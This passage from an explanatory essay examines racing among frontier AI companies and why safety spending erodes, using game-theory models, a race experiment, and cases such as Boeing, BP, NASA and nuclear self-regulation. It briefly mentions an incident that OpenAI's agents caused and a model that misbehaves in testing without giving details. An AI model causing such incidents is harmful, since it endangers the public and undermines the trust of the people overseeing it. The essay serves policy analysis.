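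The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If the companies first start counting their rivals' losses, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the loss gives every benefit of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.

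The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that result. The top row of the table is therefore an assumption, and the model estimates only the other three. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed speed.

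Gan also leaves income from customers out of the companies' goals, which makes it easier to believe that they would almost stop research for years. Including it could make such a slowdown more or less likely, because a company that slowed down would have more computing power to sell but would be selling access to an older model.

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of the three cut its research to 0.06%, the others would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. If the prize is small compared with the rest of their business, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to safety leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

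Racing also makes safety spending less effective. In Gan's model, if all three companies had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Racing also offsets some of the benefit of better safety methods. If safety research were a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once the companies sped up in response. For this reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, to slow the race.

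A larger safety budget is weak evidence that a racing company has become much safer. The company may be using part of the improvement in safety to develop AI faster, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

### An experiment with a race

The models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an online race in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

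Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, which they had measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but found that these attitudes did not.

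The rules may help explain why the higher risk made so little difference, because they gave both groups a strong incentive to make at least one unsafe move. In a nine-round game where both players always choose safely, each earns 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe move finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 90%, that move brings a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. With a maximum of 60%, the player can expect about 103.

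The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. However, the estimated effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for differences between pairs. Two players in a pair can also make similar choices without either copying the other.

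The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safely, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe development next, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, being behind was associated with a slightly lower estimated chance of choosing unsafe development again.

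The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Unsafe choices in that group differed significantly from those in the other two, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. A caption reports more unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regressions and the discussion point to less.

The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player faced the same competition and only the risk varied. It also leaves out the central problem in the race models, since a player's unsafe choices could never destroy the rival's winnings. At most, it suggests that people respond to what a rival has just done, and that raising a penalty may not help while a small amount of cheating is still profitable.

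### From games to companies and states

A game's relevance depends on whether its assumptions describe the people involved. Some statements by AI executives fit a race in which each would slow down if the others did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both answers as the puzzle their model is meant to solve.

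A race could also explain why companies ask for regulation while investing billions in going faster. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita thinks companies may do this to relieve the pressure from rivals, even if they have no concern for the public. Critics say regulation would protect existing companies from new competitors. Either motive could lead a company to call for regulation, so the details of the rules it supports are better evidence of its motive than its support for regulation in general. A company that wants relief from the race should accept limits on its own speed, while one that wants protection should prefer rules that mostly burden newcomers.

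Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks fits a simple race less well. It looks like a mistake in the two-company example, where being careful always loses. It makes more sense in race models where companies choose how much to spend on safety, because a racing company still spends something to avoid a disaster that would lose it the prize. The delay might also have protected the company's reputation or its model weights, which most race models leave out.

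The models are least reliable about the size of these effects, because nobody has measured how much an extra month of testing reduces a company's chance of leading the market, or how much risk it removes. Most of these models predict that companies will be careful if caution puts them at only a small disadvantage, and that they will race if the disadvantage is large.

One dispute about states is whether their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. People who want their country to race often assume that racing is better whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this, arguing that racing sacrifices safety, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race too. The last argument matters only if the opponent would otherwise hold back. In the two-company example, a rival goes fast anyway, so provoking it makes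 no difference. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where companies may either race or hold back, provoking a rival could prevent an outcome that both prefer.

Governments can make rules for companies in their own country, but no court can impose rules on rival powers. Gan's common rule covers only domestic companies. If foreign competitors were close behind, a government might refuse to adopt the rule for the same reason that a single company refuses to slow down.

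Two states could agree to inspect each other's work, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development and makes it less stable near the end. The two-company example suggests one possible reason, because a company there gained by breaking away if its rival took more than 31% of the race to respond. Suppose inspectors need six months to discover cheating. With three years left, that delay is 17% of the remaining time, too little for a state to gain by cheating. With one year left, it is half the remaining time, so a state would gain by cheating, and one that expects its opponent to cheat then has a reason to do it first.

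## Whether safety spending lasts when nothing goes wrong

A company's safety spending can shrink even without competition. The company can benefit from a safety program for years and then cancel it, because when nothing goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the program is preventing accidents or is not needed.

### How a good program loses its budget

Suppose a program costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It saves the company an average of $20 million a year in accident losses, but nobody sees the saving. The company has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident if it runs the program, and a 74% chance if it doesn't. After ten years without an accident, a manager can't clearly tell what the $100 million achieved, but knows that canceling the program would save $10 million this year.

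A manager who understands all this may still gain by canceling the program. Suppose managers stay in the job for three years and receive 1% of whatever they save. Canceling the program earns the manager $300,000 and raises the chance of an accident during those three years from about 3% to 9%. If an accident would cost the manager $2 million in pay and reputation, the manager's expected loss is only about $115,000. Shareholders save $30 million but have an expected loss of $60 million.

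In practice the manager may risk even less, because equipment wears out slowly and experienced staff leave one by one. If the danger rises only in the fourth year, the accident happens under a successor. A manager who expects to stay for 15 years has more reason to keep the program.

When a company has an accident that it could have prevented cheaply, its managers may have misjudged the risk, served themselves at the owners' expense, or taken a sensible gamble for the company and lost. Investigators struggle to tell these explanations apart because they examine only companies that had accidents. Statistical studies have an advantage because they also include companies that cut safety spending and had no accident.

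### Airlines, factories and mines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens. After Rose adjusted for flight length, experience and general improvements in safety, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, this is equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

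This estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but the link grew stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it less likely that the link arises because some managers are good at both profits and safety. The link seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. The largest may find it easier to raise money, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. If closer oversight is the reason, inspections help keep safety spending steady when profits fall.

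According to BYU News, Madsen found that accidents at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. They became 7% less likely for every 10% by which profits were above or below it. An airline near its target may be tempted to cut costs because a small saving can determine whether it meets the target.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found something similar among companies whose profits stock analysts try to predict. A company's share price can fall sharply when it narrowly misses a forecast. eBay's fell 22% after a one-cent miss, according to their own summary of the research, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Using injury records from 2002 to 2011, they found that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that just met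 or barely beat the forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and cuts to the kind of spending that includes training and oversight.

The effect was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. So making a company bear more of the cost of accidents may also help protect its safety budget in a bad quarter. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, perhaps because analysts ask about safety as well as profits.

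Debt also leaves companies with less money for safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt was higher by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day.

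Indebted companies might differ from others in ways that also affect injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three things that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. These were a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, and swings in the oil price, which changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses. The results implied that a fairly large rise in cash flow (one standard deviation) would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. Unmeasured differences could still explain each result, but it would be quite a coincidence if they skewed all three in the same direction.

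Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. If injuries caused even part of that difference, companies short of cash were cutting safety spending that their own shareholders would have wanted to keep.

More money doesn't always make a workplace safer, though. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income rises and falls with world prices. Injuries fell when a mine received more cash and nothing else changed. But when the price of its metal rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially, because each hour spent on precautions now meant more lost revenue. A frontier AI company in a boom is in much the same position, because it can afford more safety research but each week of delay costs it more in sales.

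### When new owners make workplaces safer

Workplace safety can improve even under private-equity firms, which buy whole companies and try to resell them at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examined 244 American companies that such firms had bought and taken off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. Compared with similar workplaces in the same industry, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% between the four years before a buyout and the four years after. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also found violations less often, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

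The new owners had a financial reason to reduce injuries. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private-equity firm to sell. Injuries also fell more at companies that had shown signs of pressure for short-term results, which fits Caskey and Ozel's findings, though Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Injuries fell less at companies that the buyout left with more debt.

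Hospital patients have fared worse under the same kind of owner. Newser's *ER Deaths Climb After Private Equity Takes Over* (2025) reports that emergency-room deaths rose by 13%, or seven per 10,000 visits, after private-equity firms bought hospitals, compared with similar hospitals they didn't buy. A factory owner pays for an injured worker through compensation and lost production. But emergency patients seldom choose their hospital, and their families may never learn that it was short of staff.

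Even with worker safety, it is unclear how often the spending pays for itself. MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) describes one case, the aluminum company Alcoa, where chief executive Paul O'Neill set a goal of zero injuries at all 342 facilities. To get there, managers had to understand and control the manufacturing process much better, which also lowered costs and improved quality. O'Neill stayed for more than a decade, long enough to see the benefits.

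But Alcoa is one success, and people chose it as an example because it succeeded. In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), Mark Pagell and colleagues used 25 years of data on more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon and found that those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive. They could not explain why from the data. If the finding holds elsewhere, some employers who neglect safety are correctly judging their own interest.

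### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that new engines would make it up to 15% more fuel-efficient. Boeing was leaning toward a completely new plane that might be ready near the end of the decade. In the spring of 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than ten years, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, explains what followed.

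The larger engines could make the plane unstable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle at which the wings met the air. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training, a discount that could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

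Boeing recognized early that MCAS could lead the FAA to require simulator training. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it.

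In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion.

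Boeing may well have judged its interest correctly when it chose to put new engines on an existing plane instead of designing a new one. This saved about $7 billion and kept an important customer, and a plane with new engines doesn't have to be dangerous. Avoiding simulator training was a much worse bet. If the training would have cost Boeing $400 million and prevented an $18 billion disaster, avoiding it made financial sense only if the chance of that disaster was below about 2%. Boeing had good reason to doubt that the chance was so low after its own pilot's test, and far more reason after the first crash.

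Boeing wasn't short of money either. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends. The trouble had more to do with what its employees knew and what the company rewarded. The MAX's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to avoid simulator training, and the chief technical pilot later boasted of saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$". By the time of the second crash, that pilot had left for Southwest, and the program's general manager and chief engineer had moved to other senior jobs at Boeing.

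Investors gave no warning. Boeing's shares stood at $383 a few weeks before the first crash and at $440 shortly before the second.

### BP from Texas City to the Gulf of Mexico

BP took over a refinery in Texas City when it merged with the oil company Amoco at the end of 1998. It soon told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and asked for another 25% cut for 2005. The head of the Texas City refinery argued that the plant was in too poor a condition for the second cut and got part of the money restored. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed the workers reported exceptional fear of a catastrophe.

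On March 23, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack, and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that in 2002 BP had considered connecting the stack to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapor safely, but had chosen a cheaper option. It concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the refinery vulnerable.

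The Board also examined BP's bonus formula for the refinery's staff, in which cost counted for half and safety for a tenth. The only safety measure was the rate of personal injuries, on which the refinery did well. But a plant can prevent cut fingers and falls while its pressure valves and alarms deteriorate, so managers earned bonuses for safety as the risk of an explosion grew.

The disaster cost more than $1.5 billion, about a month of BP's profits that year. Cost-cutting across all its refineries may therefore have looked like a risk BP could afford. A new chief executive, Tony Hayward, promised in 2007 to focus "like a laser" on safety. Two years later, the federal workplace-safety agency proposed a then-record $87 million fine, largely because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix.

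In April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated found that the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. On the day of the blowout, BP had sent home a team ready to test the cement sealing the well. The crew still ran a pressure test that showed the seal had failed, but they and BP's supervisors explained the readings away.

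Executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day of work because of an injury. Five years after Texas City, they were still praising a measure that was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

BP badly misjudged its own interest. The cement test would have cost about $128,000, plus perhaps half a day of drilling time at roughly $1 million a day. The spill cost BP about $65 billion, so even a $1 million precaution was worth buying if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by at least 1 in 65,000. The commission's chief counsel said he had found no case of anyone consciously putting money ahead of safety, though the commission noted that many of the risky decisions had saved time and money. BP was also large enough to pay for the damage, so being judgment-proof doesn't explain its carelessness.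 The company had a huge incentive to prevent the blowout, but the people making decisions on the well did not act on it.

### How NASA got used to damage

*What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), from the campaign group Center for AI Policy, warns AI companies that shortcuts people mean to take only once can become habits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described how this can happen without anyone meaning to take a shortcut. Her example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after rubber seals in a booster rocket stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. Engineers had argued against the launch the night before, so many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule.

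Vaughan went through the records and came to a different conclusion. She called the process she found the normalization of deviance. Engineers first found damage to the seals in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, decided the joint could tolerate it and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, and accepted it too. Each step followed NASA's procedures and seemed reasonable to the people taking it.

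The space shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there was still a 38% chance that all 24 would succeed. Frontier AI companies have even less evidence, because they replace their models every few months and one model's record without accidents is little reason to think the next will be safe.

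NASA reorganized its safety work after Challenger, but in February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come loose during launch and made a hole in the wing. The board that investigated found that the pattern Vaughan described had returned. The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to hit it, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for images of the wing during Columbia's flight, managers refused and expected them to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

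The shuttle program's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA's safety staff were the people best placed to object, but they relied for funding on the programs they were supposed to check.

NASA probably had as strong an interest in preventing the Challenger and Columbia accidents as any organization could. Each accident killed its own astronauts, destroyed a spacecraft worth billions of dollars and stopped flights for more than two years, and NASA had already been through this once before Columbia. An AI company can drift in the same way if it releases a model that misbehaved in testing and nothing bad happens. A slightly worse result from the next model then looks normal. Writing down a limit before the tests begin makes the drift easier to notice, but NASA had written limits too, and its managers came to accept exceptions.

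## Industries that police their own members

NASA's managers had grown used to damage that would have alarmed an outsider. Some industries send outsiders into each company from other companies in the same business, which gives them a selfish reason to be alarmed. This is a form of self-regulation, in which an industry sets safety rules and enforces them on its own members. It makes sense when one company's accident would hurt all of them.

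Suppose an industry has 26 companies, and one careless company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would lead the government to shut every company's plants for months. If the shutdown would cost each of the other 25 companies $400 million, each can expect to lose an average of $4 million a year. An inspection program that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would save each of them $2 million a year, so none would pay for it alone. Together they would save $50 million a year, so they would all gain by splitting the cost.

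Self-policing stops working if customers respond to an accident by moving to a safer competitor, because other companies then profit from the accident. It is also harder in an industry with thousands of small companies, where each can let the others pay for safety and hope nobody notices. The inspectors have to know the work well enough to recognize a bad excuse, and a company that ignores them has to lose more than it saves.

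Even in a perfectly run scheme, companies count only the industry's losses. The 25 companies would turn down a program that cost $60 million a year, even if it also saved the people living near the plants $500 million.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and operators who misunderstood what was happening let part of a reactor's core melt. Nobody died, but the cleanup took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. The undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985, and federal regulators made other utilities shut down similar reactors for changes. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators recovered in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

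That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon spill, describes how INPO worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where they also watched crews handle simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want people to think safety meant ticking boxes.

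Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor that a former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

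The grades also affected insurance. The utilities' jointly owned insurer could look at them but not copy them, and it charged better plants less. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover anyway.

INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, or a little under $1 million per reactor. It paid industry salaries, which government agencies often can't match, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

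Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), calls this communitarian regulation, which relies on shared standards and the opinion of one's peers more than on formal commands. But peer pressure alone was slow to work on Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate and sent more inspectors and sterner letters. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered it to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. This showed other utilities that INPO had real influence, although the NRC had shut the plant.

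World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) reports figures on the industry's progress that James Ellis, INPO's president, gave the Deepwater Horizon commission. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six.

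INPO can't take all the credit for this. Every utility with a reactor had joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, because an idle reactor costs almost as much to own as a running one. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that reactors' operating performance rose about 10% after states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few companies bought many of the plants.

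The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than the fall in emergency shutdowns. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a watchdog group's report that accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry, quotes an NRC commissioner from 1985 as saying that the agency had put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50. So even if safety had not improved, the industry had about an even chance of a clean record.

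The industry also came close to a serious accident. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving about a centimeter of metal to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had been spreading for years without INPO's reviewers or the NRC's inspectors catching it.

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chair, Bill Reilly, said in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) that the government would have to back it very strongly. The commission also wanted it to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, but the oil companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. INPO, by contrast, cannot lobby for nuclear power, and Ellis listed independence among the conditions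 for effective self-regulation.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

The chemical industry also feared that the public would blame every company for one company's disaster. After the Bhopal leak, Canadian companies started a program called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. They assessed their own progress, and outsiders could not see how any one company had done.

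King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the promise made a difference. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 member and non-member companies from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and type.

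Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates more slowly. Members had also been dirtier to begin with, and companies with bad records had the most to gain from joining. King and Lenox argue that a company could benefit from the program's good name without doing the work, because the association didn't punish anyone for failing to follow the codes. It could expel a member but had not done so.

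*Changing Business as Usual* judges the program more favorably. It cites research in which executives of leading companies pressured laggards at industry meetings. That may well have happened, but King and Lenox's evidence suggests it didn't reduce pollution much.

Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger suggest that the program reduced accidents but not pollution. In the first, which covers 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. In the second, which covers 1988 to 2010, membership cut accidents by about 3 a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. Companies choose whether to join, so both results depend on how well the economists separated the program's effect from other differences between companies that join and those that don't.

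If both findings are right, they fit the selfish explanation rather well. An explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, so members have a reason to help one another prevent it. They have less reason to help one another prevent routine pollution, which harms people slowly and rarely makes the news.

In the 2000s the American association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The accident study covers years before and after this change, so its overall result can't show what certification added. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) provides more direct evidence from another program, ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits. It found that American plants that had adopted the standard complied better with air-pollution law.

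Anderson's doubts about letting sellers pay for their own tests also apply to pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

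### Airlines and confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before passing on the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually escapes punishment, and a federal rule stops the FAA from using the report as evidence unless it involves an accident or a crime. People have since filed more than two million reports.

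Pilots report safety problems largely out of self-interest, but reporting protects them only because the FAA has the power to punish them and has promised not to use it. Airlines also share data from their flight recorders, which Congress has shielded from public release. After a crash, federal investigators publish their findings, and the law bars the use of their report in lawsuits for damages. Similar protection might ease Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages AI companies from looking for faults.

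An airline that rejected the reporting programs would still need the FAA's permission to fly, and since 2018 every scheduled airline has had to run a formal system for finding and managing risks. The programs therefore add to strict legal requirements and have never had to replace them. They also depend on people being willing to report problems, and Boeing, for example, did not disclose its test pilot's alarming result.

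Sharing data prevents accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched records the FAA already had and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a nautical mile of each other near the airport, with less than 400 feet between their altitudes.

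### Whether AI companies could do the same

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so they could keep track of one another. It is less clear whether they share a reputation. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as one of three reasons public opinion about AI changed. OpenAI's agents caused the incident, but people became alarmed about the whole industry. However, OpenAI also used the incident to advertise its next model, and companies that can win customers by looking safer than a rival have less reason to help that rival avoid trouble.

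Inspection is also more awkward for AI companies than it was for the utilities, which mostly sold power in different regions and lost little by showing one another their plants. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a lot about how to beat it. Outside evaluators could inspect the companies instead, but they would need the same access and have to understand the newest models about as well as the people building them.

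The AI industry's main safety body so far is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum supports safety research and publishes advice on testing models. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. INPO similarly posts lessons from its inspections on a private website, without naming the plant. But the Forum's agreement did not let it inspect or grade its members.

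The same companies have also made promises to the government. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, so a low score doesn't prove that it has none. But unless someone checks, outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping its promise.

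### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

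The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could hack into other systems or help with biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
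- An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't require them to publish the audits. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. As Gan noted, it doesn't limit speed either.

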